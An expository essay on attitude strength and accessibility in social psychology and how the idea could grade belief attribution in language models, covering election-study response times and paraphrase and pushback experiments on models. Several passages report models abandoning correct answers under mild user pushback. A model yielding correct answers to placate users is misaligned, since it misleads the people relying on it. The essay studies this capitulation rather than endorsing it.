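# Attitude strength and accessibility as a graded basis for attributing belief

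## What attitude strength is, and why it bears on belief in language models

Attitude strength is a term from social psychology for how durable a person's attitude is and how much it affects what that person thinks and does. Two voters may give a pollster the same answer, but one may drop it at the first objection while the other votes on it for twenty years. Psychologists and political scientists have spent decades learning to tell such people apart. More recently, computer scientists have similarly begun to ask how firmly large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hold to what they state as true.

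The question comes up because models' answers can change when a question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions, each worded several ways. They had a model write the paraphrases, discarded any that failed two automatic checks of meaning, and turned off the randomness in the models' text generation so that any change in an answer had to come from the wording. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but results on individual questions varied much more. For the least consistent pairings of model and test, 23% of questions got a different grade after rewording, and 47% of the sets of paraphrases drew conflicting answers.

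The newest commercial model in that study was GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the frontier. Not every test finds this much movement, either. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models 262 small dilemmas, such as whether to get a dog or a watercolor out of the rain first, and found no reliable shift in their choices under paraphrase. But that result concerns overall rates of choice, which were fairly steady in the other study too, even though answers to single questions were not.

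Models also change their answers when challenged. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models counterarguments to answers they had got right. The models abandoned about half of those answers on average, but the rate differed by 80 percentage points between the most and least steady models.

A yes-or-no verdict on belief fits all this badly. Suppose a model gives the same answer in four wordings out of five, then abandons it when a user objects. Neither yes nor no accounts for both its consistency across the four wordings and its reversal after the objection. Faghih and colleagues report two scores for each model, the share of questions it gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in every wording. A yes-or-no verdict requires choosing one of these standards, or an arbitrary point between them, and that choice determines what the model counts as believing without any new evidence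 about the model.

### Nonattitudes

Survey researchers had the same problem with people. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the work of the political scientist Philip Converse, who studied a panel of American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On policy questions, a person's answer in one year only weakly predicted their answer two years later, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Ordinary changes of mind could not easily explain this, because the overall split of opinion hardly shifted and answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. Converse proposed that the public falls into two groups on such questions, those with fixed opinions and those with none. People in the second group pick an answer more or less at random, to oblige the interviewer or to hide their ignorance, and these answers are called nonattitudes. On one question, about power and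 housing, this two-group model fitted the data almost perfectly, and in the extreme case it implied that up to 80% of people had no real position.

Other researchers reanalyzed the same interviews and argued that imprecise questions made stable opinions look unstable. Smith's objection, which matters more here, was that Converse's two groups hide a range. Some people have no idea what the question refers to, some understand it and form a sincere opinion on the spot, and some arrive with a prior view that is weak or confused. It is unclear whether Converse meant to count this last group. Smith concluded that attitudes and nonattitudes lie on a continuum, which is already a graded view of how well a survey answer reflects an attitude.

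Converse also counted people who openly said they had no opinion. The number who say so depends heavily on whether the questionnaire offers that option. In a 1978 experiment that Smith cites, 4.7% of respondents answered "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question explicitly offered "don't know" as a choice, 22.4% chose it.

Faghih and colleagues report figures that show something like this, although they do not describe it in these terms. They used SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions whose answers are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of the questions right in their original wording and 6.8% right by majority vote across the paraphrases, yet its grade changed on 21.8% of them. Gained and lost correct answers can account for at most 15.9 points of that. On the remaining questions, the model must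 have given a wrong answer in one wording and declined to answer in another. Those changes look more like the responses of someone with no view, who guesses on one occasion and admits ignorance on the next, than like a belief coming and going.

### Attitudes and beliefs

The research on people is mostly about attitudes, while the research on models is mostly about beliefs. Using the same terms for both should not obscure this difference.

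Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as someone's general evaluation of a target, which can be nearly anything, such as a political candidate, a painting or a new law. The evaluation can be favorable or unfavorable. Belief here means taking a proposition to be true. For example, thinking that a new reservoir will lower water bills is a belief, while favoring the reservoir is an attitude.

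Beliefs and attitudes are connected. The expectancy-value model, a classic theory from the 1960s, treats a belief as the probability a person gives to an object having some attribute. The person's attitude comes from multiplying that probability by how good or bad they find the attribute, then combining the results for all the attributes they have in mind. On this account, two people can agree on every fact about the reservoir and still have opposite attitudes to it, because one cares about cheap water and the other about the valley it will flood. Some attitudes don't come from beliefs at all. A nonsense word gives people nothing to believe, yet they grow to like it merely from seeing it repeatedly.

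So findings about attitudes do not automatically carry over to beliefs. The biggest difference is that factual beliefs have a right answer. There is no such standard for judging whether someone who turns against a candidate has changed their mind for the better. But when an objection makes a model change its answer to an arithmetic problem, the change is a correction, a new mistake, or a swap of one wrong answer for another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 short replays on eleven frontier models, comparing each model's responses with and without a line of pushback. They point out that a single flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without writing out any working.

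Resistance to change is therefore not always desirable in a belief. Strength describes only how firmly someone holds an attitude, not whether they should. A model that never changed its beliefs would score perfectly on resistance, but people could not correct its mistakes.

### What makes an attitude strong

The idea of attitude strength grew out of studies in which people's stated attitudes didn't match their behavior. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported that American hotel and restaurant owners expressed far more hostility to serving a young Chinese couple than they showed when such a couple arrived. Many studies found similar gaps, and by 1969 one prominent review had concluded that attitudes predict behavior poorly. *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength* (Miller and Peterson, 2004) describes how researchers then stopped asking whether attitudes predict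 behavior and started asking which attitudes do. Their general answer was that only strong attitudes do.

The standard definition of attitude strength, given by the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty in 1995, is "the extent to which attitudes manifest the qualities of durability and impactfulness". A durable attitude persists over time and resists attempts to change it, and an impactful one affects how a person processes information and guides what the person does. Itzchakov and Haddock, in *Attitude strength as a novel predictor of willful ignorance*, illustrate this with two imaginary opponents of animal testing. Bryant dislikes the practice and tries not to buy products that involve it. Jordan regards it as a grave moral wrong, has read widely about it and goes to protests. Both would give the same answer on a survey that offered only "for" and "against".

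Three of these four marks apply to a language model fairly directly. An answer is resistant if the model keeps it after a user objects. A statement affects the model's thinking if the model draws on it when answering related questions, and affects its behavior if the model acts on it during a task, such as writing a program or making a purchase. Persistence is harder to apply. In people, it means that an attitude lasts through months or years of ordinary life. A model's parameters normally stay fixed between conversations, so time alone does not change its answers, and any variation has to come from the text it is given or from random sampling. Rewording a question is perhaps the nearest equivalent, but it is not the same test.

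Strength consists of the four marks. A longer list of properties only predicts it, including how certain people say they are, how important they say the issue is to them, how readily the attitude comes to mind (its accessibility), how much they know about the subject, and how mixed their feelings are. Luttrell and Sawicki (2020), in *Attitude strength*, argue that researchers have often confused these predictors with the marks that define strength. Itzchakov and Haddock, who cite that article, still describe certainty and importance as defining features.

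This may sound like bookkeeping. It isn't. High blood pressure predicts strokes, but a doctor who defined a stroke as high blood pressure would never discover a patient with one and not the other. In the same way, anyone who defines a strong attitude as a certain one can never find out that certainty sometimes fails to make attitudes last. Luttrell and Sawicki report that such failures happen. Under some conditions the indicators do not predict durability or impact at all, and under others they predict the opposite. (Whether the indicators even measure a single thing is a further dispute.)

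Extremity is how far an attitude lies from neutral. Extreme attitudes tend to be stronger than moderate ones, and the evidence for this outweighs the evidence against, but an extreme attitude can still be weak. Tormala and Rucker describe experiments in which people who had made a difficult choice between two options held extremely favorable attitudes to the one they picked, but often abandoned those attitudes after even slight negative feedback. In the best-known example, from 1960s research on cultural truisms, people strongly endorsed statements such as that it is useful to brush one's teeth daily, but were very easily argued out of them because they had never had to defend them.

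Similarly, claims that a model considers about equally probable can differ in strength. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The first two claims look equally secure when considered individually, but the one about Oslo is more fragile because the model has not ruled out an incompatible claim.

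In experiments, a language model's confidence predicts attitude strength, but imperfectly. Researchers often gauge confidence by asking a model the same question many times and checking how often its answers agree. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that even answers that agreed every time could collapse quickly when mildly distracting context was added. Huang and Zhang found that pushback had several times more effect on questions where a model was close to undecided. Yet in the most affected cases, about half of the total effect came from items on which the model was certain. Confidence therefore belongs among the indicators of strength, for models as for people, but a measure that equated the two would miss the cases where confident answers give way, which anyone relying on a model most needs to know about.

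### Asking people, and watching them answer

Researchers can measure an indicator of attitude strength in two ways, which the psychologist John Bassili distinguished in 1996 and Miller and Peterson set out in detail. "Meta-attitudinal" measures rely on people's own reports about their attitudes, while "operative" measures tap the process of judgment itself or the retrieval of information from memory. To measure knowledge, for example, a researcher can ask how well informed someone feels about immigration policy or test how much the person knows about it. To measure accessibility, the researcher can ask how quickly an opinion comes to mind or time the answer.

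Bassili thought operative measures were better than self-reports because they do not depend on people's insight into themselves and usually require no extra questions. Bassili also had evidence that an index of three operative measures predicted stability and resistance to counterarguments better than a matching index of self-reports did. Miller and Peterson resist the general conclusion, citing work by Allyson Holbrook and Jon Krosnick, who in 2003 compared both kinds of measure for knowledge, ambivalence and accessibility. The two measures of each property were almost uncorrelated, and they predicted different outcomes, including political activism and how people evaluated candidates. In the subtitle of their chapter *Operative and meta-psychological manifestations of attitude accessibility*, Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) describe the two kinds of measure as capturing two different constructs,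 not the same one. In a more recent review, *Attitude Strength*, Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023) hold that researchers can measure each strength-related property both ways and that both measures are useful.

That result is a problem for anyone hoping to measure "the" certainty of a person, and it should make researchers careful with models, where both kinds of measure are easy to obtain. The counterpart of self-report is asking a model how confident it is. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) did this on a scale from 0 to 5 and then tried to talk the models out of their answers. Answers that eventually changed had started with an average stated confidence of 4.2, so high stated confidence offered limited protection against persuasion. Asking models to state their confidence also made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's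 resistance by an average of 18.7 percentage points. The paper contrasts this with psychological research in which repeatedly expressing an attitude made people more resistant. The comparison is loose, since rating one's confidence once is not much like expressing a view several times.

For a language model, the nearest thing to an operative measure is the probability it gives to an answer, or a reading of its internal activity. Dies and colleagues used the second, training a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and estimates whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They preferred this to asking models for their own probabilities because the answers may not be well calibrated and can change with the prompt. But a probe is a less direct measure than timing a person's answer with a stopwatch. Researchers have to train it on statements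 they have already labeled, so its output depends on their labels and training as well as on the model.

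## The 1984 election study: answer speed, votes and later behavior

Researchers can learn about attitude strength from the speed of people's answers only if strong attitudes produce quick answers. The usual explanation for why they would comes from the social psychologist Russell Fazio, who since 1982 has treated an attitude as an association in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. Fazio (2007) writes in *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* that people can associate cockroaches with "yuck" just as they associate "bread" with "butter". The association can be strong or weak, regardless of how the evaluation arose.

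When someone comes across an object, a strong link between the object and their evaluation of it brings the evaluation to mind quickly and with little effort. The evaluation then affects how they see the object and the situation, and they act on what they see. Ewoldsen, Rhodes and Fazio (2014), in *The MODE Model and Its Implications for Studying the Media*, give the example of a diner who spots a bug in a favorite restaurant. If the diner has a strong negative attitude to bugs, this one looks nasty at once, the meal becomes unpleasant, and the diner wants to leave or get rid of the bug. Social norms affect how the diner responds. In a student bar the diner might squash the bug, while in an expensive restaurant they would speak quietly to the manager. An attitude that never comes to mind plays no part in this process, however extreme it would look on a questionnaire.

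Because links vary in strength, Fazio places attitudes on a continuum, building on Converse's work on nonattitudes. At one end, a person has no stored evaluation and has to make one up if a pollster asks. Further along, an evaluation exists but takes effort to recall. At the far end, just seeing or hearing of the object activates the evaluation, even if the person is busy with something else and doesn't notice. The same person can be at both ends for different objects, as when a college basketball fan has ready opinions of dozens of players but none about spices. Smith had described such a continuum, and Fazio adds a claim about what varies along it and a way to estimate where a person's attitude falls.

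The definition deliberately leaves out behavior. Some earlier writers defined an attitude as the consistency in what a person says and does about an object. On that view, someone who praises a policy and then votes against it has no attitude toward it, so researchers cannot ask how well attitudes predict behavior. Fazio treats an attitude as a piece of knowledge, no more hypothetical than knowing that ants are small but strong, and leaves researchers to discover its effects. Other psychologists still regard attitudes as constructs that researchers invented to explain observations. Researchers who study the beliefs of language models face the same choice.

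### Shoppers, debates and votes

Fazio and Williams (1986) tested the theory on a large sample of townspeople during the presidential race between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Fazio, Williams and Powell (2000) describe the procedure in *Measuring Associative Strength*. In June and July 1984, the researchers invited shoppers at a mall to take a short opinion survey. Participants heard tape-recorded statements and answered each by pressing one of five buttons, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The statements included "A good president for the next four years would be Ronald Reagan" and a similar one about Mondale. A marker on the tape started a clock at the candidate's name, and the button press stopped it. Since Reagan's name came last, the clock started just as people learned whom they were judging.

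Starting the day after the November election, the researchers telephoned the participants and asked whether they had voted and for whom. Attitudes from the summer predicted votes well overall, but much better among people who had answered quickly. In the fast group, attitudes toward Reagan accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in voting (a correlation of about .89), compared with 44% in the slow group (about .66).

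According to Ewoldsen and colleagues, the difference between the fast and slow groups appeared among people whose attitudes were equally extreme, so more extreme views in the fast group do not explain it. A pollster who recorded only people's answers would have missed that one group's votes were more predictable than the other's. This is the best-known evidence that a graded measure can add information to a record of what people say.

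The figures of 80% and 44% are shares of variance, not shares of voters. *Response time to opinion survey predicts what voter likely will do* (2006), an article in the Ohio newspaper The Vindicator, reported that fast answerers were nearly twice as likely as slow ones to have voted for the candidate they had said they would support, which is probably a loose reading of these figures. As a rough illustration, if attitudes and votes each had only two values and split evenly, correlations of .89 and .66 would mean that about 94% of fast answerers and 83% of slow ones voted in line with their attitudes.

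Fazio and Williams also tested how attitudes relate to people's judgments of events, a step between attitude and action. Participants judged how well each candidate had performed in the televised debates, and their attitudes from months earlier predicted these judgments better when the attitudes were more accessible. Ewoldsen and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment with a similar result, in which people read a study favorable to capital punishment. Supporters with highly accessible attitudes thought the study was sounder than other supporters did, while opponents with accessible attitudes judged it more harshly than other opponents.

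*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) cites Fazio's 1990 suggestion that highly accessible attitudes can guide people who have little motivation or capacity to think. How automatically an attitude comes to mind may not matter when people have plenty of both. A presidential campaign gives voters months to think, so it is puzzling that accessibility mattered so much. One possible explanation, given the debate result, is that accessibility mattered throughout the campaign by affecting how people judged each debate, and not only when they voted.

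A more serious limitation is that the researchers measured how quickly people answered but did not control it. Something else, plausibly party identity, could have produced both the quick answers and the loyal votes. In the Vindicator article, the political scientist Robert Huckfeldt explains that people with strong political affiliations can use them to produce a ready answer, whereas others have to weigh several issues and are more likely to change their minds when they learn something new. If party identity did produce both, answer speed would still help predict votes, but accessibility might not be what keeps people loyal.

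### Making an attitude more accessible

Laboratory experiments can partly avoid this problem by changing accessibility deliberately. In *Attitude Accessibility as a Function of Repeated Attitudinal Expression*, Powell and Fazio (1984) had people express their attitudes to an issue zero, one, three or six times on a survey, then timed their answers to a further question about it. Repeated expression made people faster, but not by the same amount with each extra expression. An earlier experiment had produced a similar effect by having people copy their ratings onto several forms. Speed therefore depends partly on a person's history with a particular attitude, not only on what sort of person they are.

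It was less clear whether speed in answering a direct question shows how readily an attitude comes to mind when nobody asks. Fazio and colleagues tested this in 1986 with a task that did not require people to consider their attitudes. Participants saw the name of an object, which they had to remember and recite afterwards, and then an adjective, which they had to judge as good or bad in meaning as fast as they could. The object's name sped up their judgments more when the adjective matched their attitude to the object, and this effect was larger for objects they had evaluated quickly earlier. The experimenters chose the objects for each participant based on that person's answer times.

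Researchers dispute whether repetition changes only accessibility. Powell and Fazio reported that it did not make attitudes more extreme, but Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) saw good reason to expect that it would. They pointed out that Powell and Fazio had not published the average extremity scores, and had tested for extremity separately within each of four sets of issues, comparing different people. The main test of speed combined all four sets, so an effect on extremity could more easily have gone unnoticed than an effect on speed. If Downing and colleagues are right, repeating an attitude changes it as well as making it faster to express, which makes it harder to credit later behavior to speed alone.

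### Speed compared with stated certainty

Bassili (1993), in *Response Latency Versus Certainty as Indexes of the Strength of Voting Intentions*, compared timing people's answers with the simpler method of asking how sure they are. In a computer-assisted telephone survey, Bassili timed answers to a question about how people intended to vote and also asked them how final their intention was. Answer time was the better predictor of mismatches between the intention and the actual vote.

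This result gives timing only limited support, because a single question about finality is a weak measure of certainty. Holbrook and Krosnick later found that self-reports and operative measures predict different outcomes, which is another reason not to assume that answer speed would outperform self-reports in every such comparison.

Quick answers also predicted votes better than slow ones in a survey by Bassili, described by Fazio and colleagues, that used neither shopping malls nor special buttons. During the three weeks before the 1990 Ontario election, interviewers asked people which party they thought they would vote for. Bassili told The Vindicator that each extra second of delay cut the chance of someone turning out and voting for the named party by 8%, so that a five-second pause cut it by 40%. This can only be a rule of thumb for short pauses, because at that rate the chance would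 fall to zero by 13 seconds.

Later tests have given mixed results. Elliott, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence that attitude accessibility augments the relationship between speeding attitudes and speeding behavior*, found that drivers' attitudes to speeding were more closely related to their speeding when those attitudes were accessible. But Meyer and Schoen (2014) confirmed their predictions about answer speed in only a few cases, and their results depended partly on how they measured it. Some people are quick to answer everything, so raw times mix the strength of an attitude with a person's general pace, and a researcher has to decide how to separate them. Meyer and Schoen recommend checking by default whether the results survive a different choice. (What would even correspond to answer speed in a language model is less obvious.)

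The most interesting result concerns people who said they would "perhaps" participate. Those who said it quickly were rather unlikely to participate, while those who said it slowly were considerably more likely to. The meaning of a fast answer therefore depends on what the answer is. A quick "perhaps" did not show a firm commitment to the middle of the scale. It seems more like a polite no, though that is only a guess.

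### What the pooled studies show

The correlations in the election study are high for this field. Kraus, in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995), combined 88 studies and found a mean correlation of .38 between attitudes and later behavior. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) pooled 797 studies and found a correlation of .41 for behaviors of average difficulty under average social pressure. Greater difficulty or pressure weakened the correlation. Voting is fairly easy and the ballot is secret, which probably raised the correlations Fazio and Williams found.

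The election study's methods probably also raised its correlation between attitudes and votes. Kraus found higher correlations in studies where people reported their own behavior, where the participants were not students, and where the attitude questions were as specific as the measure of behavior. The election study asked townspeople how they had voted, and its survey statements were close to the choice on the ballot.

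Kraus also compared the attitude–behavior correlation between attitudes high and low in each of five properties: certainty, stability, accessibility, direct experience of the object, and agreement between a person's feelings and thoughts about it. Kraus expressed each difference as *q*, the gap between two correlations after a standard transformation that makes gaps comparable at different points on the scale. The average *q* was .39. A gap of that size centered on Kraus's overall mean would separate a correlation of about .20 from one of about .53. The gap between fast and slow answerers in the election study is roughly .6 on this measure. But .39 is an average across five properties, so it does not show how much accessibility contributes by itself.

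The election study also doesn't show what causes what. Someone who has voted Republican for thirty years may answer quickly because of all those votes, and then vote Republican again for the same reasons as before. Research on smoking has the same problem. In a study that Ewoldsen and colleagues describe, students' written attitudes to smoking accounted for 35% of the variation in how much they smoked, while measures of how quickly they answered questions about their own attitudes and other people's wishes accounted for 77%. But the outcome was how much the students already smoked, and years of smoking or refusing cigarettes could easily have made their answers quicker. In a later study of high school freshmen, accessible attitudes predicted recent risky behavior, such as smoking and drinking, but the accessibility of family and friends' wishes predicted their intentions for the next six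 months.

Glasman and Albarracín addressed this problem by including only studies in which people formed an attitude to something new, such as an unfamiliar puzzle, a candy bar they had never tried or a proposal for new university exams. Participants therefore had no long history of behavior toward the thing they were judging. This rule excluded the election study, since voters already knew Reagan and Mondale. Across the remaining 128 experimental conditions from 41 studies, with 4,598 participants, the mean attitude–behavior correlation was .52.

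In an experiment with candy bars, some participants tasted the bars, while others saw advertisements for them once or repeatedly. People who saw the advertisements once took an average of 3.1 seconds to report their attitudes, and those attitudes correlated .48 with their later behavior. After repeated advertisements, the average time fell to 2.6 seconds and the correlation rose to .69. People who tasted the bars answered at almost the same speed as those who saw repeated advertisements, and the correlation was .78.

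Glasman and Albarracín analyzed the whole collection by comparing studies with one another and by comparing the conditions within each report. For the within-report analysis, they correlated the level of a property in each condition with the strength of the attitude–behavior link in that condition, then averaged the correlations across reports.

| Property | Attitude–behavior correlation in studies low in the property | In studies high in the property | Within-report effect |
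|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | .53 | .59 | .66 |
| Confidence | .52 | .59 | .44 |
| Accessibility | .55 | .59 | .40 |

All three effects were statistically significant within reports. Between studies, only stability had a reliable effect when Glasman and Albarracín analyzed all the conditions together. The within-report figures are probably the better guide to accessibility, because answer times depend heavily on the procedure. Average times were under a second in one set of experiments and around three seconds in the candy experiment, but this doesn't mean that attitudes to candy were three times weaker. However, a report needed only three conditions to be included in the within-report analysis, which is few for a correlation. The result for confidence was also less secure, because it lost significance when they used a more exact estimate of the effects.

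Results could also be uneven within a single experiment. In one, participants reported the same new attitude three times over two weeks, and all four groups answered faster each time. In two groups, the correlation between attitude and behavior rose slightly with each report. In the third it went from .29 to .48 and back to .29, and in the fourth from .62 to .56 to .78. Each report also came closer to when participants acted, so even the steady increases could partly reflect the shorter gap.

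Because the attitudes were new, people had no past behavior toward the object that could explain why accessible attitudes predicted what they did next. In many of the experiments, the researchers also decided who would try the object or see information about it repeatedly. In a statistical model of the results, repeated expression and direct experience appeared to affect behavior by making attitudes more accessible, as Fazio's theory predicts. Confidence seemed instead to keep attitudes stable, since people who doubt an attitude are more likely to rethink it when the time comes to act.

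None of this completely isolates the effect of accessibility. Repetition may also make attitudes more extreme, as Downing and colleagues argued, and the statistical model still rests on correlations between the properties. Glasman and Albarracín acknowledge that such data cannot always establish the order of causes. The studies also covered only new attitudes, and an opinion of a puzzle formed ten minutes ago is very different from a lifelong attachment to a political party. Only one study took place in the field. The others were mostly done in laboratories with college students, and researchers measured behavior either immediately or within about two weeks.

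### Stability over time

Stability had the largest effect of the three properties in the table, but unlike accessibility and confidence, it is part of the definition of strength. The finding that stable attitudes guide behavior therefore links durability with impact. This link is partly obvious, because an attitude that someone has dropped before acting can hardly guide the action.

It is hard to test properly whether stable attitudes predict behavior better. Suppose researchers measure attitudes in May, then measure attitudes and behavior together in June. Their stability score includes the same May attitude that they are using to predict behavior. People may also adjust what they report in June so that their attitudes and behavior match. And the score can't be used in May to forecast behavior, because it depends on the attitudes measured in June. Conner, van Harreveld and Norman (2022),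 in *Attitude stability as a moderator of the relationships between cognitive and affective attitudes and behaviour*, avoided these problems by taking measurements in four rounds. They used the first two rounds to measure how stable each person's attitude was, the third to measure the attitude used for the prediction, and the fourth to record behavior.

The researchers built up to this design over three studies. In the first, they asked 909 people about physical activity in only two rounds, four weeks apart. Each additional point of favorable feeling about exercise, on a 13-point range, went with 0.089 more units of activity at the second round among people whose feelings were relatively unstable, and 0.167 more among those whose feelings were relatively stable. The difference was smaller but remained after the researchers accounted for past activity. People's judgments of how useful or healthy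 exercise was showed a similar but weaker pattern, which disappeared when the analysis also included feelings. The later studies covered several health behaviors in three rounds (281 people) and starting to smoke in four rounds (3,371 people). The effect of stability was smaller in these stricter tests but did not disappear.

A strong attitude helps predict what someone will do, but past behavior can predict it better. Even in the first study, the best single predictor of how much people exercised was how much they had exercised before, with a correlation of .65, compared with .45 for feelings.

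Intentions show the same pattern, with a wider gap. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, extend the idea of strength from attitudes to intentions, such as planning to exercise five times a week. They cite an analysis of seven studies in which intentions correlated .60 with physical activity when they were stable and .27 when they were not. People whose intentions to eat healthily stayed stable over six months were also more likely than others to eat as they intended over the next six years. Conner and Norman suggest that certainty and importance may strengthen the link between intentions and behavior largely by making intentions more stable, which is close to what Glasman and Albarracín concluded about confidence in attitudes.

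They also give reasons for caution about reading these correlations as causal. In reviews of studies that only measured intentions and later behavior, the average correlations were between .40 and .48. When researchers changed people's intentions experimentally, the effects on behavior were equivalent to correlations of only .08 to .18. How behavior is measured also matters. In one review, intentions and people's sense of control over their behavior together explained 26% of the variance in physical activity when people reported it themselves, but 12% when researchers measured it objectively.

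## Stored view or answer made on the spot: repeated questioning of people and models

A quick answer may come from a lasting attitude that guides behavior, but its speed does not show how the person arrived at it. On Fazio's account, the person retrieves an evaluation already stored in memory. Psychologists sometimes call this the "file-drawer" view. In *The Construction of Attitudes*, Schwarz and Bohner (2001) defend the rival construction view, on which people asked for an opinion usually form a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

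People rarely go through everything they know about a subject. They stop once they have enough to feel reasonably sure. Some considerations come to mind almost every time, while others come up only because of something the person has just heard or read. In one experiment, some people first answered a question about which party Colin Powell, a widely respected general, had recently joined. They then rated the Republican Party more favorably than people who had not answered it, because Powell had become part of their picture of the party. Others answered a question about which party had offered Powell a presidential candidacy that he had declined. They rated the party less favorably, because Powell had become a high standard to compare it with.

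Opinions formed on the spot can still be stable. Answers stay the same when the same considerations come to mind each time, or when different ones support the same answer, as when someone favors a new reservoir in May because of water bills and in June because of drought. These answers are also quick, because the person has no conflicting considerations to weigh. Schwarz and Bohner explain strong attitudes similarly. In their account, people think more about issues that matter to them, so more considerations come to mind regularly, and a single new argument makes less difference.

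Both accounts therefore predict that quick answers will tend to be stable and to guide behavior. An automatic reaction doesn't prove whether a stored evaluation exists either. Fazio's priming experiment, in which the name of an object sped up people's judgments of words that matched their attitude to it, looked like better evidence for stored evaluations. But Schwarz and Bohner cite later experiments by John Bargh and colleagues, who found the effect even for weak attitudes when they measured attitudes well before the task and had participants pronounce the words instead of judging them. In *Attitude Construction* (2007), Schwarz adds that people automatically evaluate objects they have never seen before, for which they can't have stored anything. Schwarz and Bohner admit, however, that an extreme version of their view is unrealistic, since people can remember that a movie was boring after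 forgetting everything that happened in it.

### The same opinions, seven times

Koriat and Adiv (2011), in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, tested a version of the construction view by asking people for the same opinions repeatedly. Forty-one psychology students at the University of Haifa answered yes or no to a list of controversial issues, such as the death penalty and legalized abortion. They went through the list seven times over two days, in a new random order each time and with other questionnaires in between. A computer timed each answer, and the students then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis covered 48 issues.

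The students repeated their first answer 94% of the time in later rounds. On average, a student gave the same answer in all seven rounds on 90% of the issues. Both figures would be slightly higher if Koriat and Adiv had not replaced two people who never changed an answer.

Koriat and Adiv explain both the stability and the exceptions with a sampling model. For each issue, a person has a pool of considerations in memory, each favoring yes or no. To answer, the person draws at most seven at random and goes with the majority. Confidence depends on how well the drawn considerations agree, so it estimates whether another draw would produce the same answer.

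Suppose a person's pool of considerations is 90% favorable on one issue and 60% favorable on another. If the person always draws seven, the probabilities are as follows.

| Outcome | 90% favorable pool | 60% favorable pool |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the seven are favorable, so the person says yes | 99.7% | 71% |
| The person gives the same answer on two occasions | 99.5% | 59% |
| The person gives the same answer on seven occasions | 98% | 9% |
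| At least six of the seven are favorable | 85% | 16% |
| The first three all agree | 73% | 28% |

The last row accounts for speed. In the model, a person stops early if three considerations in a row point the same way, which usually happens at once with the 90% pool but not with the 60% pool. (Stopping early changes the other figures slightly.)

The model also predicts that people will be slower and less confident when they give an answer that is unusual for them, even though the question is the same, because such answers tend to rest on narrow majorities. Someone whose pool is 60% favorable will sometimes draw a mostly unfavorable set and say no. At least six of the seven considerations agree in 22% of this person's yes answers but in only 6.5% of the no answers.

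The students' answers fitted this prediction. On issues where a student's answer changed, confidence averaged 60 for the more frequent answer and 45 for the less frequent one. The more frequent answer took 2.3 seconds and the less frequent one took 3.5. Confidence was highest, at 79, on issues where students always gave the same answer.

The speed and confidence of a student's first-round answer also helped predict whether the student would repeat it. Answers that were repeated in at least three of the six later rounds had taken 2.8 seconds in the first round, compared with 4.6 seconds for the others. Average confidence was 77 for the repeated answers and 54 for the others. When Koriat and Adiv excluded issues on which a student always gave the same answer, the difference in confidence was still clear, but the difference in speed shrank to 3.8 seconds against 4.5 and was no longer statistically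 significant. Speed seems mostly to have separated the issues on which students always gave the same answer from the rest.

None of this rules out stored evaluations, because students could have remembered their earlier answers. The average response time fell from 2.9 seconds in the first round to 2.0 in the second, then hardly changed, as one would expect if students were remembering. Koriat and Adiv therefore also compared students with one another in the first round alone. On average, 78% of students chose the more popular answer to an issue. They were more confident than the others (78 against 62) and faster (2.9 seconds against 3.9). Koriat and Adiv conclude that people draw on largely shared considerations, so the popular answer is usually the one that most of a person's own considerations support.

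A defender of stored evaluations could reply that people hear and repeat popular opinions more often, which would strengthen those opinions in memory. Students also agreed with their own first answers 94% of the time, whereas by a rough calculation two students picked at random would have agreed about 70% of the time. Either the pools differed a good deal from student to student, or the students were remembering what they had said.

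Koriat and Adiv also warn against relying on a single answer. A person may have low confidence because their considerations are mixed, or because their considerations mostly favor one side but the ones they drew on for that answer were unrepresentative. In the second case, they will probably give the opposite answer next time. Only repeated questioning can distinguish the two cases, and the study had too few observations per student to test this.

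### What could count as speed in a language model

Repeated questioning is much easier with language models than with people. A model that starts a new conversation has no record of its earlier answers unless someone supplies one, so researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times without earlier answers affecting later ones. A model also builds each answer afresh instead of retrieving a finished one. It produces text in small units called tokens, computing the probability of every possible next token at each step. What it learned in training stays in its parameters, which are perhaps comparable to the students' pools of considerations.

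Computing time per token is a poor substitute for a person's response time. A standard model puts each token through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. Differences in timing mostly reflect the hardware, the length of the text and how many people are using the system.

A better candidate is the probability margin, which *RelayGen* (2026) defines as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 5%, the margin is 85 percentage points. If the figures are 48% and 45%, the margin is only 3 points, and a small change to the prompt could reverse the answer.

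Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, tested whether probabilities of this kind predict stable answers. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sort customers' banking queries and newsgroup posts into 20 categories, then shuffled the order of the categories. Shuffling changed 17% of the banking answers and 19% of the newsgroup answers. The model gave every answer after a single pass through its layers, without writing anything first, so response times would not have helped distinguish firm answers from shaky ones.

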